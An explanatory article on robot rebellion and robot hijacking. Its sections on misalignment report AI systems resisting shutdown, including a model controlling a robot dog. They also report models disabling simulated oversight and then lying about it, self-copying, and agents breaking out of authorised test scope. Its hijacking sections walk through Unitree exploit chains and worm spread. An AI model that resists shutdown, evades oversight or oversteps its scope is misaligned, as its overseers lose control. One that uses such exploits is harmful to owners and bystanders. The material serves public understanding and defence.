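# Robot Rebellion and Robot Hijacking: The Risks and the Case for Addressing Them Before Deployment

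## What robot rebellion and robot piracy mean

Robot rebellion and robot piracy are two ways a robot could end up harming the people around it. In robot rebellion, robots harm the people they serve because of their own control system, not because of an intruder. In robot piracy, or hijacking, someone takes control of a robot without the right to do so. The term does not refer here to the illegal copying of software or films. The idea of robot rebellion comes from 1920s theatre, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study a more sober version of it. Robot piracy is a computer security problem, and researchers have already taken over commercially available robots.

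Robot rebellion and robot piracy can look alike. In an invented example, Jonas's household humanoid robot is emptying the dishwasher while his neighbour Marta stands next to it. The robot's right arm swings out and hits her on the shoulder, hard enough to leave a bruise. This could be a rebellion, an act of piracy, a fault, or a nasty trick by Jonas.

### What counts as a robot

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means that motors or other powered parts move it. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what it senses. More simply, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts on the physical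 world through motors. The draft fourth edition that ISO has sent to its members keeps the same core wording.

By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner and Jonas's humanoid are both robots. An arm that a person steers remotely at every moment is not, and ISO classifies it as a "robotic device". The distinction can change during use, because Jonas's humanoid becomes a remote-controlled machine while a hijacker steers it by hand.

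A connected device, or smart device, is any object with a computer and a network link, from a light bulb to a car. Many robots are connected devices, but a factory arm with no network link is not, and an intruder would have to reach it in person. Engineers use the wider term cyber-physical system for any system in which software controls physical equipment, including robots, cars and water plants. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on humanoid security, write that humanoids depend on operating systems, network protocols and internet updates, as an office server does, but also move heavy limbs under strict timing and safety limits. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, write that whoever breaks into the digital part of such a system may be able to control the physical part.

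### Where the idea of rebellion comes from

The word "robot" and the robot uprising both reached the public through *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play about a factory that makes artificial workers. At his brother Josef's suggestion, Čapek named the workers after *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. They are made of artificial flesh and have no motors.

Early in the play a manager describes an occasional fault called "Robot's Cramp", in which a robot flings down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. He attributes this to a mechanical breakdown, and the factory destroys the robot. Helena, a visitor who wants to liberate the robots, thinks it may be a sort of revolt, but neither of them can prove their explanation. Ten years later a robot named Radius declares that he wants no master, and a manifesto orders robots everywhere to kill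 all humans. Dr. Gall, one of the factory's scientists, then confesses that he secretly altered the "irritability" of a few hundred robots, and Helena admits that she asked him to.

So even in the founding story the uprising has a human cause, because someone inside the factory changed the robots' design without disclosing it. The play has no hijacking, but it does have a massacre that is not a rebellion, in which robot soldiers kill more than seven hundred thousand civilians, evidently on their commander's orders.

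In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), every robot has three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two. Asimov aimed the laws at robots that turn on their makers, and they protect poorly against piracy because the second law does not distinguish an owner's orders from an intruder's. In a real robot, such laws would probably be software, which an intruder with enough control over the computer could delete.

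The modern worry about robot rebellion is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Misalignment doesn't require hatred, which usually drives rebels in fiction. The most extreme form of the worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain control. One blow in a kitchen falls well short of that if Jonas can still switch the robot off. Hijacking is also different, because the wrong person controls the robot. Policymakers use the term "loss of control" more loosely. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that it already appears in a California bill and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although policymakers still lack a shared, workable definition.

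### From the camera to the motor

Jonas's robot is imaginary, but its insides can be modeled on those of a real one, the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), who works for the robot security company Alias Robotics, took apart the G1 and mapped its hardware and software. He calls robots "networks of networks", in which data runs from sensors to computers to motors and back.

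To empty a dishwasher, the robot first uses its sensors. A depth camera detects the plates and may also detect Marta. Microphones pick up speech, and sensors in the body track the position of its limbs. The G1 has 43 degrees of freedom, or roughly 43 separate joint movements, to track.

These readings go to computers inside the robot, and the G1 has two. When it starts up, a supervising program launches the other programs in a fixed order. The network connection and update software start first, then Bluetooth, then the software for walking and arm movement. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 such services.

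The programs exchange data through messaging software. On the G1 this includes ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, an open-source toolkit for building robots. One program publishes a message, such as the position of a plate, and every program that subscribes to that topic receives it. The G1's version of ROS 2 came out in June 2020, and its developers stopped issuing fixes for it in May 2023. Any flaw found later remains unless the robot's maker fixes it.

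The next stage is motion control. One program estimates the body's position and movement, the main motion controller computes the next movement, and separate programs run the left and right arms. In Mayoral-Vilches's measurements, the main motion controller alone used about one and a half processor cores. It outputs a stream of numbers, which circuits called motor controllers turn into electric current. When the arm swings at Marta, the last electronic event is a motor controller delivering the specified current.

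Jonas's phone app can also reach the robot by Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link that many robots use for first set-up, before they have the home Wi-Fi password. The G1 uses WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a web browser, for live connections. The maker's cloud service, a set of servers on the internet, helps the phone and robot connect and makes remote operation possible. The maker can also replace the robot's software over the internet through the update channel.

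An outsider could enter at any of these links, and an error could arise at any of them with no outsider involved.

| Link | A way in for an outsider | An error without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Laser light that creates a false distance reading | Glare hides Marta from the camera |
| Onboard computers | A flaw in the operating system, or direct access to the circuit board | A program crashes or runs late |
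| Messaging software | A forged movement command | A message arrives late or never |
| Motor controllers | Altered limits on speed or force | A joint sensor gives the wrong angle |
| Phone app | A radio link that accepts strangers | Jonas presses the wrong button |
| Maker's cloud | A stolen account, or a break-in at the maker | A server sends a command to the wrong robot |
| Update channel | A tampered update | A faulty update reaches every robot of the model |

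The update channel gives an attacker the widest access. Someone who controlled it could rewrite the software in Jonas's kitchen robot and in other robots elsewhere, from the programs that read the camera to those that move the arms. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots might be one software update away from serving an adversary.

Surve and colleagues divide the same machine differently, into seven layers: the physical body, sensing, data processing, messaging, decision-making, the application, and the social interface through which people deal with the robot. They collected 39 kinds of attack from 89 studies and found that the weak points cluster where one layer meets the next, for example where a camera's signal becomes data for the planning software. They argue that this reflects how humanoids are built, not what researchers chose to study. A review of published attacks can't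 fully settle that, since it contains only the attacks that somebody thought to try. It is harder to dispute their other observation, that a humanoid works among people who can walk up to it and reach its circuit boards, whereas an office server sits behind a locked door.

### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner has not allowed. To attack the system, someone still has to find the flaw and use it. Publicly listed vulnerabilities carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that makers and researchers can refer to the same flaw. For instance, CVE-2023-52660 is a flaw in the camera software for the type of processor inside the G1. A malicious program already on the machine could use it to cause a crash. Mayoral-Vilches reports that researchers had classified more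 than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems by 2020.

A vulnerability's severity depends on what it lets an intruder do. Some vulnerabilities expose only a single camera image. The most serious give root access, which is full administrative control over a computer. An intruder with root access to the computer that drives the motors can move the arms, switch off safety limits that exist only in software, and erase the records afterwards.

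A worm is malicious software that spreads from one machine to the next without human help. If the flaw in Jonas's robot were in its BLE link, a worm could in principle spread from it to a similar robot in the flat next door, and then to others, without the intruder having to break into each one.

### Four causes of one blow

In a malfunction, a part or a program fails to do its job. For example, the sensor in a robot's right elbow might give a false angle, so the motion controller corrects for a bend that isn't there and the arm flies out. Nobody intended the arm to hit anything, and the software was working towards the right goal using incorrect data.

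Misalignment can cause the same blow even when nothing in the robot is broken. Suppose the maker trained the controller to put dishes away quickly and gave too little weight to people standing nearby. The arm then takes the shortest path from dishwasher to cupboard and hits Marta's shoulder on the way. Only misalignment, of the four causes, can amount to rebellion, because a robot with a broken elbow sensor, for example, isn't acting against anyone. In a more serious form, the AI system would pursue its own aim against Jonas's orders, but whether that could happen in a robot is disputed.

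In a hijacking, a stranger commands the arm, perhaps from the stairwell with a laptop or from another country. This can happen even if every part works and the controller is well trained. Deliberate misuse can produce the same sensor readings, as when Jonas quarrels with Marta, opens the app and swings the arm himself. The difference is that Jonas has the right to operate the robot, which sensors can't detect.

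The causes can also combine. An intruder may alter the robot's AI model or mislead it with words, so that the robot's own planning produces the harmful movement. Vermeer and colleagues list hostile states and a rogue AI system among those that might exploit a flaw common to many robots. If a misaligned AI on a distant server broke into the robot in Jonas's kitchen, that would be a hijacking of the robot, though it might also be called a rebellion by the AI on the server.

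Marta can't see any of this, because all four causes move the robot through the same motors. The movement itself is also weak evidence. A jerky swing suggests a fault, but a clumsy intruder would produce one too, and a smooth, well-aimed blow could come from Jonas, a stranger or a badly trained controller. Anything the robot says as it strikes is equally weak evidence, because whoever controls the computer can also control the loudspeaker.

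An investigator might not be able to determine the cause from the robot's records. A log can show that a command came through the app, but a thief with Jonas's password leaves the same entry as Jonas, and an intruder with root access can forge or delete the log. To tell misalignment from malfunction, the investigator would also need to know how the maker trained the controller and what the maker intended the robot to do. The maker has that information and may also have the best record of the blow. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 kept connections open to outside servers and sent them data from its sensors and motors. If Jonas's robot does the same, Marta may have to ask its maker for the evidence.

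## Could robots turn on people without being attacked?

Robots have killed people without being hijacked since at least 1979. Those deaths look like industrial accidents rather than rebellions. AI researchers argue that a robot could come to resist people trying to stop it, even without malice. Critics reply that machines have no motive to revolt, and that talk of revolt draws attention away from the companies that build them.

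### How a goal could make a robot hard to stop

Makers rarely write down everything they want from a household robot. They pick something they can measure, such as the number of plates in the cupboard after ten minutes, and train the control software to score well on it. AI researchers use the term goal misspecification for cases where the measure is a poor stand-in for what the maker meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, also describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

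Jonas's robot could go wrong in either way, and at first the result might only be a nuisance, such as dirty plates in the cupboard. The danger arises because a robot that has been switched off can't raise its score by putting away plates. Staying on helps with that goal and almost any other a maker might choose, which is why philosophers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal. A planning program good enough to predict the effect of the off switch might therefore steer the robot away from Jonas's hand, just as it steers around a chair.

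The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned this reasoning into a theorem, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley imagines an agent near a shutdown button that somebody may press. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or try to press it itself. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and will press the button itself if it prefers what follows a press.

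In an example with invented numbers, Jonas's kitchen robot earns one point for each plate it puts away. It puts away 20 plates if left running and 8 if Jonas presses its stop button early. There is a 30 per cent chance that he will press the button, but the robot can cut that chance to 5 per cent by staying out of his reach. If it does nothing to avoid him, its expected score is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 8, or 16.4 points. If it stays out of reach, its expected score is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 8, or 19.4 points. A controller that maximises only this score will keep away from Jonas, even though nobody programmed it to avoid him.

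The difference is three plates, so the maker could remove the incentive by deducting four points whenever the robot dodges the button. The robot would then no longer meet Thornley's assumption that it is indifferent to tampering, which Thorstad notes some natural replies to the theorem also reject. But the deduction only works for kinds of dodging the maker thought of. A robot that loses points for backing away might still score well by shutting the kitchen door on Jonas.

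Thorstad also doubts the argument more broadly, because an AI system may have many goals at once, including respect for people's wishes. Survival may help with one goal but conflict with others, and the argument doesn't establish how the system will weigh them. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something foul it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep working but stop when asked.

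Thorstad thinks there is far too little support for the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. But a household robot can be dangerous on a much smaller scale. Thorstad expects even sceptics to accept that some leading AI systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene substantially, and one such situation in Marta's kitchen would be enough to endanger her.

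Some experimental evidence comes from a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad considers the most comprehensive so far. They gave maths problems to 13 leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Partway through, a notice warned each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still managed to answer further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, cut Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

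Researchers at Google DeepMind stopped three leading models from resisting shutdown by explaining how to comply with it. Giving the models a reason for the shutdown also worked. Confusion over conflicting instructions explains these results better than a drive to survive, although the models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after a person pressed the off button. It did so less often when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

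The effect of clear instructions is somewhat reassuring for a robot's maker, which can write them in advance. It is less reassuring for Marta, because she finds out whether the maker wrote them well only when she tries to switch the robot off.

### What a body adds

Vermeer and colleagues argue that losing control of an AI system would have worse consequences if the system had a body, because it could then act on the physical world in many different ways. They are most concerned about robots that move freely, handle objects well and run on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical form of AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can. They cite a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI could arrive before 2030, and surveys in which AI researchers suggest it may be further off.

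Vermeer and colleagues count self-driving cars and drones as robots, and by that definition millions are already in use. They warn that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them. Their table of threats sorts possible harms by severity and by who is behind them.

| Who is behind it | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General warfare that combines people, AI and robots |
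| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign that combines people, AI and robots | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extorting money | Single or scattered assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

The worst case that Vermeer and colleagues describe in detail is a coordinated attack by robots, drones and driverless vehicles on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It would endanger the million people who live or work in the area and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

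In every row of the table, people are responsible for the harm. A misaligned AGI appears only in the accompanying text, as something that might organise attacks on the scale of a hostile state. RAND therefore mostly describes hijacking, and gives more limited support to fears of rebellion. If an AI system did start to act against people, there might already be large numbers of mobile, dexterous machines in homes and streets for it to use. The harm it could do would depend on the machines, since a robot vacuum cleaner can do much less than a humanoid.

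Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is. They concede that the benefits of capable robots probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if applied properly. They still want governments to start on safeguards now. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors who have long funded research on AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. It states that donors have no influence over its findings.

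### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also simulated how the American government might respond to a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials, and had to agree on advice for the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

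The story was set in late 2025 and early 2026, in a world much like the real one. In the first of two turns, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. In the story, the attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Fictional intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

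The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and that nobody controlled them. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and didn't communicate with the players.

According to RAND, the four runs had 50 places in total. Current or former senior government figures filled 7 and government staff filled 10. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior, filled the other 33. RAND had invited officials from the intelligence agencies and from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. The mix varied widely. Current and former officials filled all 11 places in the fourth run, while the third had one official among 11 analysts.

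In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

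The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, because a government can't easily mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation in closing down networks. On this reasoning, a wrong guess could be worse than a slow response, since a show of force would drive away the partner the United States most needed against a rogue AI. Players in all four runs therefore suggested that the government invest in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

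The players doubted that the government could carry out some of these steps. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Any shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. A few players pointed out that an off switch might have to be a physical part of the machine, because compromised software might not respond to a shutdown command.

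After the second turn's news, the players discussed ways to fight the rogue AI, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve. Two groups disagreed about what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

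Like Marta with her bruised shoulder, the players couldn't tell from the harm alone what had caused it. The exercise shows how officials and analysts reason in such a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. RAND wrote the rogue AI into the script to explore loss of control, and Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how that risk would appear in reality. In the script, AI agents hijacked the robots, so any rebellion was by the agents, not the robots.

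### The case that machines have no motive

Serge Tisseron, a French psychiatrist who studies how people relate to robots, lists four risks in *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* ("The robot must remain a tool like any other") (2018), and revolt isn't among them. One is that robots' apparent autonomy will make people forget that every robot has a programmer behind it. People will then trust robots with more and more personal information, which will go to companies that often aim only to make a profit. The other risks are that people's inner lives become poorer, that they endanger themselves to save a robot they believe can suffer, and that they come to prefer predictable robots to unpredictable humans. In an interview with Université Paris Cité, Tisseron said that robots have no emotions but that their makers have a tremendous desire for power.

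Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher, has long argued against fears of runaway machines, including in his book *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), or "The myth of the Singularity". The singularity is the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence. In an interview with the journalist Grégory Aimar, Ganascia distinguished three things people may mean when they call a machine conscious. The first is projection, in which people spontaneously attribute intentions to machines, and designers build chatbots and similar products to encourage it. The second is a capacity to examine oneself and change with experience, which he thinks machines might acquire to some degree. The third is emotion, which could give a machine desires of its own, but he sees no evidence that machines can feel emotions.

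For Ganascia, anyone investigating a harmful machine must keep going until they find whoever can correct the error, which is always a human. If they stop at the machine, they won't find the source of the problem. On this view, "the robot attacked Marta" would only begin to explain what happened in Jonas's kitchen, because somebody chose the goal, the training and the speed of the arm, or set the robot to work near her.

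This is a good argument against interpreting a robot arm's jerky movement as hatred, and against letting a company blame its product. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that a robot could resist being switched off. The robot that stayed out of Jonas's reach to save three plates did so to maximise a score, without any feelings about him. Programmers write every rule that conventional software follows. Many newer AI systems instead learn much of their behaviour in training, so a company can be responsible for robot behaviour it didn't choose. Bengio and colleagues write that developers can't fully predict or control what training will produce.

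Tisseron and Ganascia make a stronger case about the decision to use such a system at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could lose control of AI because somebody deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. An account of a robot disaster that started with the robot's goal would leave out whoever released the robot.

### The accident record

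The first person known to have been killed by a robot was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. A five-storey robotic system stored and retrieved the plant's castings. On 25 January 1979, Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand because the system was giving wrong stock readings or, by another account, working too slowly. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck and killed him. A jury later found that the system had too few safeguards and awarded his family $10 million.

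Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada jumped over the barrier. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine.

Some recent videos of humanoid robots resemble attacks. In February 2025 a humanoid made by Unitree lurched towards spectators at a festival in China, and the organisers blamed a robot failure, according to press reports. A few months later another Unitree humanoid thrashed violently while hanging from a support. Cix Liv, head of REK, the company running the robot, said his team had started a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a program keeps a robot balanced by making it push against the floor. Because the feet weren't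 touching the floor, the program's corrections probably had no effect and so kept growing.

These explanations come partly from organisers and operators, who have reason to prefer mundane ones. Still, the known details of each case fit a malfunction or a mistake, and nothing in them suggests that a robot worked around an attempt to stop it. The older cases are poor evidence about the future because the machines in Flat Rock and Akashi followed fixed routines and could not predict that a person might switch them off. A robot that runs on a general-purpose AI model may be able to predict this.

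### The evidence from 2026

In a review published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require an AI system with the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability harmfully. People would also have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. Some experts consider scenarios as severe as human extinction plausible. Others consider loss of control implausible because they expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

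The review concludes that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server. But the models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. They also couldn't reliably complete important steps in copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues add that the length of tasks AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

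Later in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their software agents had exceeded their authorised scope during security tests and broken into real organisations' systems. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Neither case was a full loss of control, since people could still stop the agents. However, both make it harder to assume that such behaviour stays inside the laboratory. METR's finding also fits the argument about badly specified goals, because an agent trained to score well is more likely to be motivated by the scoring system than by hostility towards the organisation it breaks into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that researchers track warning signs, including resistance to shutdown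 and the ability to replicate without help. It also recommends continuous monitoring of the AI models with the strongest hacking abilities.

None of these agents had a robot body, and a body would be a handicap as well as an advantage. Software can copy itself to another server, but Jonas's humanoid is in one kitchen and stops when its battery runs out. To control many robots, an AI system would have to break into other people's, as the agents in RAND's exercise did, and it could use the same security flaws as a human intruder.

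### Does rebellion require intention?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a rebellion requires intention or only harmful behaviour that people can't stop. If it requires intention in the human sense, with resentment or a wish to be free, Tisseron and Ganascia have the stronger argument. Nobody has shown that a machine has such feelings, and footage of a humanoid robot flailing isn't evidence of them.

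Research on loss of control mostly avoids the question of whether AI systems are conscious. Bengio and colleagues define abilities such as deception by a system's outputs and their effects, and make no assumption about whether the system is conscious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if the AI doesn't gain it. For example, if a faulty update made thousands of household robots flail at the same time, their owners would lose control of them even though nothing else had taken control.

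A more useful test of rebellion than uncontrollable harm is whether the machine adapts its behaviour to attempts to stop it. If uncontrollable harm were enough, the transfer vehicle that killed Williams would count as a rebel, and so would a lorry with failed brakes, which rolls on in the same way whether or not anyone chases it. The plate-counting robot changes its route when Jonas moves towards the switch, and would choose another route if he blocked the first. To do this, it needs a goal and some ability to plan, but no feelings.

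By this test, the language model that acted to keep a robot dog running is closer to rebellion than any machine in the accident record, even though it hurt nobody. An investigator could apply the same test in Jonas's kitchen by putting the robot back in front of the dishwasher, with a padded dummy in Marta's place, and reaching for the off switch several times from different sides. She would watch whether the robot's movements changed to keep her away from the switch.

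## Hijacked robots: what has been shown and what has happened

An intruder can hijack a robot without any advance in AI, by exploiting a flaw in a robot that somebody already owns. Security researchers have found such flaws in vacuum cleaners, robot dogs and humanoids. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*, a paper for the American security company IOActive, Cerrudo and Apa (2017) described robots as computers with arms, legs or wheels that can do physical harm if hacked. They wrote that a hacked home robot in effect belongs to the attacker. On this view, the danger already exists and robot makers should address it immediately.

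Most of the evidence of robot hijacking comes from researchers who broke into robots to test them. These tests can prove that a robot is vulnerable to hijacking, but not that any criminal has hijacked one. Attacks on unsuspecting owners are much rarer in the public record, and the clearest case involved vacuum cleaners, not humanoids.

### IOActive's warning in 2017

Cerrudo and Apa examined technology from six companies. It included SoftBank's humanoids NAO and Pepper, home and business robots from UBTECH and ROBOTIS, industrial robots from Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics, and control software that Asratec supplies to several makers. They found nearly 50 vulnerabilities without attempting a thorough audit.

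Robots were expensive and some makers' products were hard to ship, so Cerrudo and Apa didn't have physical access to every robot. They concentrated on parts that were easier to get, such as phone apps, operating systems and firmware (the robots' built-in software). This was enough to show that an intruder could get in, but it was weaker evidence of what each robot would then do around people.

Many of the flaws were elementary. Some important services, including ones that controlled the robots, required no username or password. Most of the robots didn't properly check whether a person was allowed to install software. Most also used weak encryption or none, and some had default passwords that the owner couldn't change. Cerrudo and Apa blamed the industry's habit of turning research prototypes into products without adding any protection.

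They feared that intruders would use home robots to spy on families, injure people with sudden movements or demand a ransom. A hijacked robot with a loudspeaker might tell a voice assistant to unlock the front door. They thought intruders might use more capable future robots to start kitchen fires or poison food. To show the danger, they listed real accidents, including the death of a woman at a car parts plant in Alabama after an industrial robot restarted abruptly. Those accidents are good evidence of how much harm a robot can do, but hackers did not cause them.

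Cerrudo and Apa reported the flaws to the makers and held back the technical details, which they planned to publish a few months later. Their paper came out before the makers had dealt with the reports, so it records no repairs. It also mentions that University of Washington researchers found in 2009 that household robots didn't protect their users' security or privacy. That warning had little effect, and Cerrudo and Apa thought the situation had since worsened.

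IOActive sells security testing, so it stood to gain from alarming robot makers. But researchers have kept finding the same basic mistakes in newer and more capable robots, which supports its main finding.

### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an exploit (a working method of using a vulnerability) that could take over Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

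The attack used the Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE) link for first set-up, over which an owner's phone sends the robot the name and password of the home Wi-Fi. The robot expects this message to be encrypted, but Unitree had built the same encryption keys into its robots' software, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could send messages to the others. Makris had already published the keys on X in July. The robot also checked whether the sender was an authorised user, but anyone with the keys could easily pass the check.

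An intruder who had got this far could hide commands in the Wi-Fi name or password. The robot would run those commands with root access when it next tried to join the network. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris said an attacker could instead hide a program that starts up with the robot, sends out data and stops the owner from installing new firmware.

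A worm based on UniPwn could spread from robot to robot. Because the attack needs only a Bluetooth link, a hijacked robot could search for other Unitree robots within range and take them over in the same way, without human involvement. IEEE Spectrum attributes this conclusion to the researchers and describes no actual outbreak.

Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids share much of their software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, traces the firmware of all Unitree models to one body of code from MIT's Cheetah robot. A mistake in that code could therefore affect both kinds of robot.

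Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They made little progress over some weeks of messages, and after Unitree stopped replying in July, they decided to publish. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris had earlier found a backdoor in the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, and he wondered whether the company was adding such flaws on purpose or was just careless, which he considered equally bad. Nothing published about UniPwn shows which explanation is right, though careless programming would be enough to explain it.

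Some of the affected robots were already working among the public. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. Makris said he and Finisterre had tried to warn the force before publishing but received no answer.

In February 2026 a weakness in how Unitree's robots protect their software updates also became public. According to an entry in the vulnerability database of NIST, the American standards agency, an attacker could obtain the key material that protects the updates, alter an update and have the robot accept it as genuine. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree sold at the time. But the attacker would still have to get the altered update onto the robot, and the entry notes that nobody had publicly documented a way to do this without the owner's knowledge.

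### UniBLEed, August 2026

Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, spent about three months studying the G1 and published his results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. He described two ways to gain root access to the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and loudspeaker. He tested them on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model.

To exploit one of them, CVE-2026-76639, an intruder had to be on the same network as the robot. The G1's chatbot accepted uploaded files with almost no checks, so an intruder could plant a program in a folder that another part of the software trusted and then have the robot run it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10.

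The other, CVE-2026-76640, started over Bluetooth and involved Unitree's cloud service. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains the steps:

1. A stranger near the robot asked it for a package containing its secret key. The robot handed this over without Bluetooth pairing, but in encrypted form, and only Unitree's servers could decrypt it.
2. The stranger sent the package to those servers from an ordinary free Unitree account. The servers decrypted it without checking whether the account's holder owned that robot.
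3. With the key, the stranger could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network under his control.
4. A memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software then gave him root access. To make this step reliable, Laflamme used the network flaw to find out where the program sat in the robot's memory.

Unitree apparently designed this system so that nobody could open a robot's package without the company's help. The encryption worked as intended, but the company's servers fulfilled requests from anyone.

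Laflamme also built a version that spread by itself from one hijacked G1 to a second. He tested it on only two robots in one room, so we know that such a worm can make one jump but not how far it would get. A worm keeps spreading only if each hijacked robot comes within range of more than one vulnerable robot on average. If Jonas and one neighbour own the only two G1s in the building, the worm stops at the neighbour's flat. In a warehouse or laboratory with dozens of G1s, it might reach every one.

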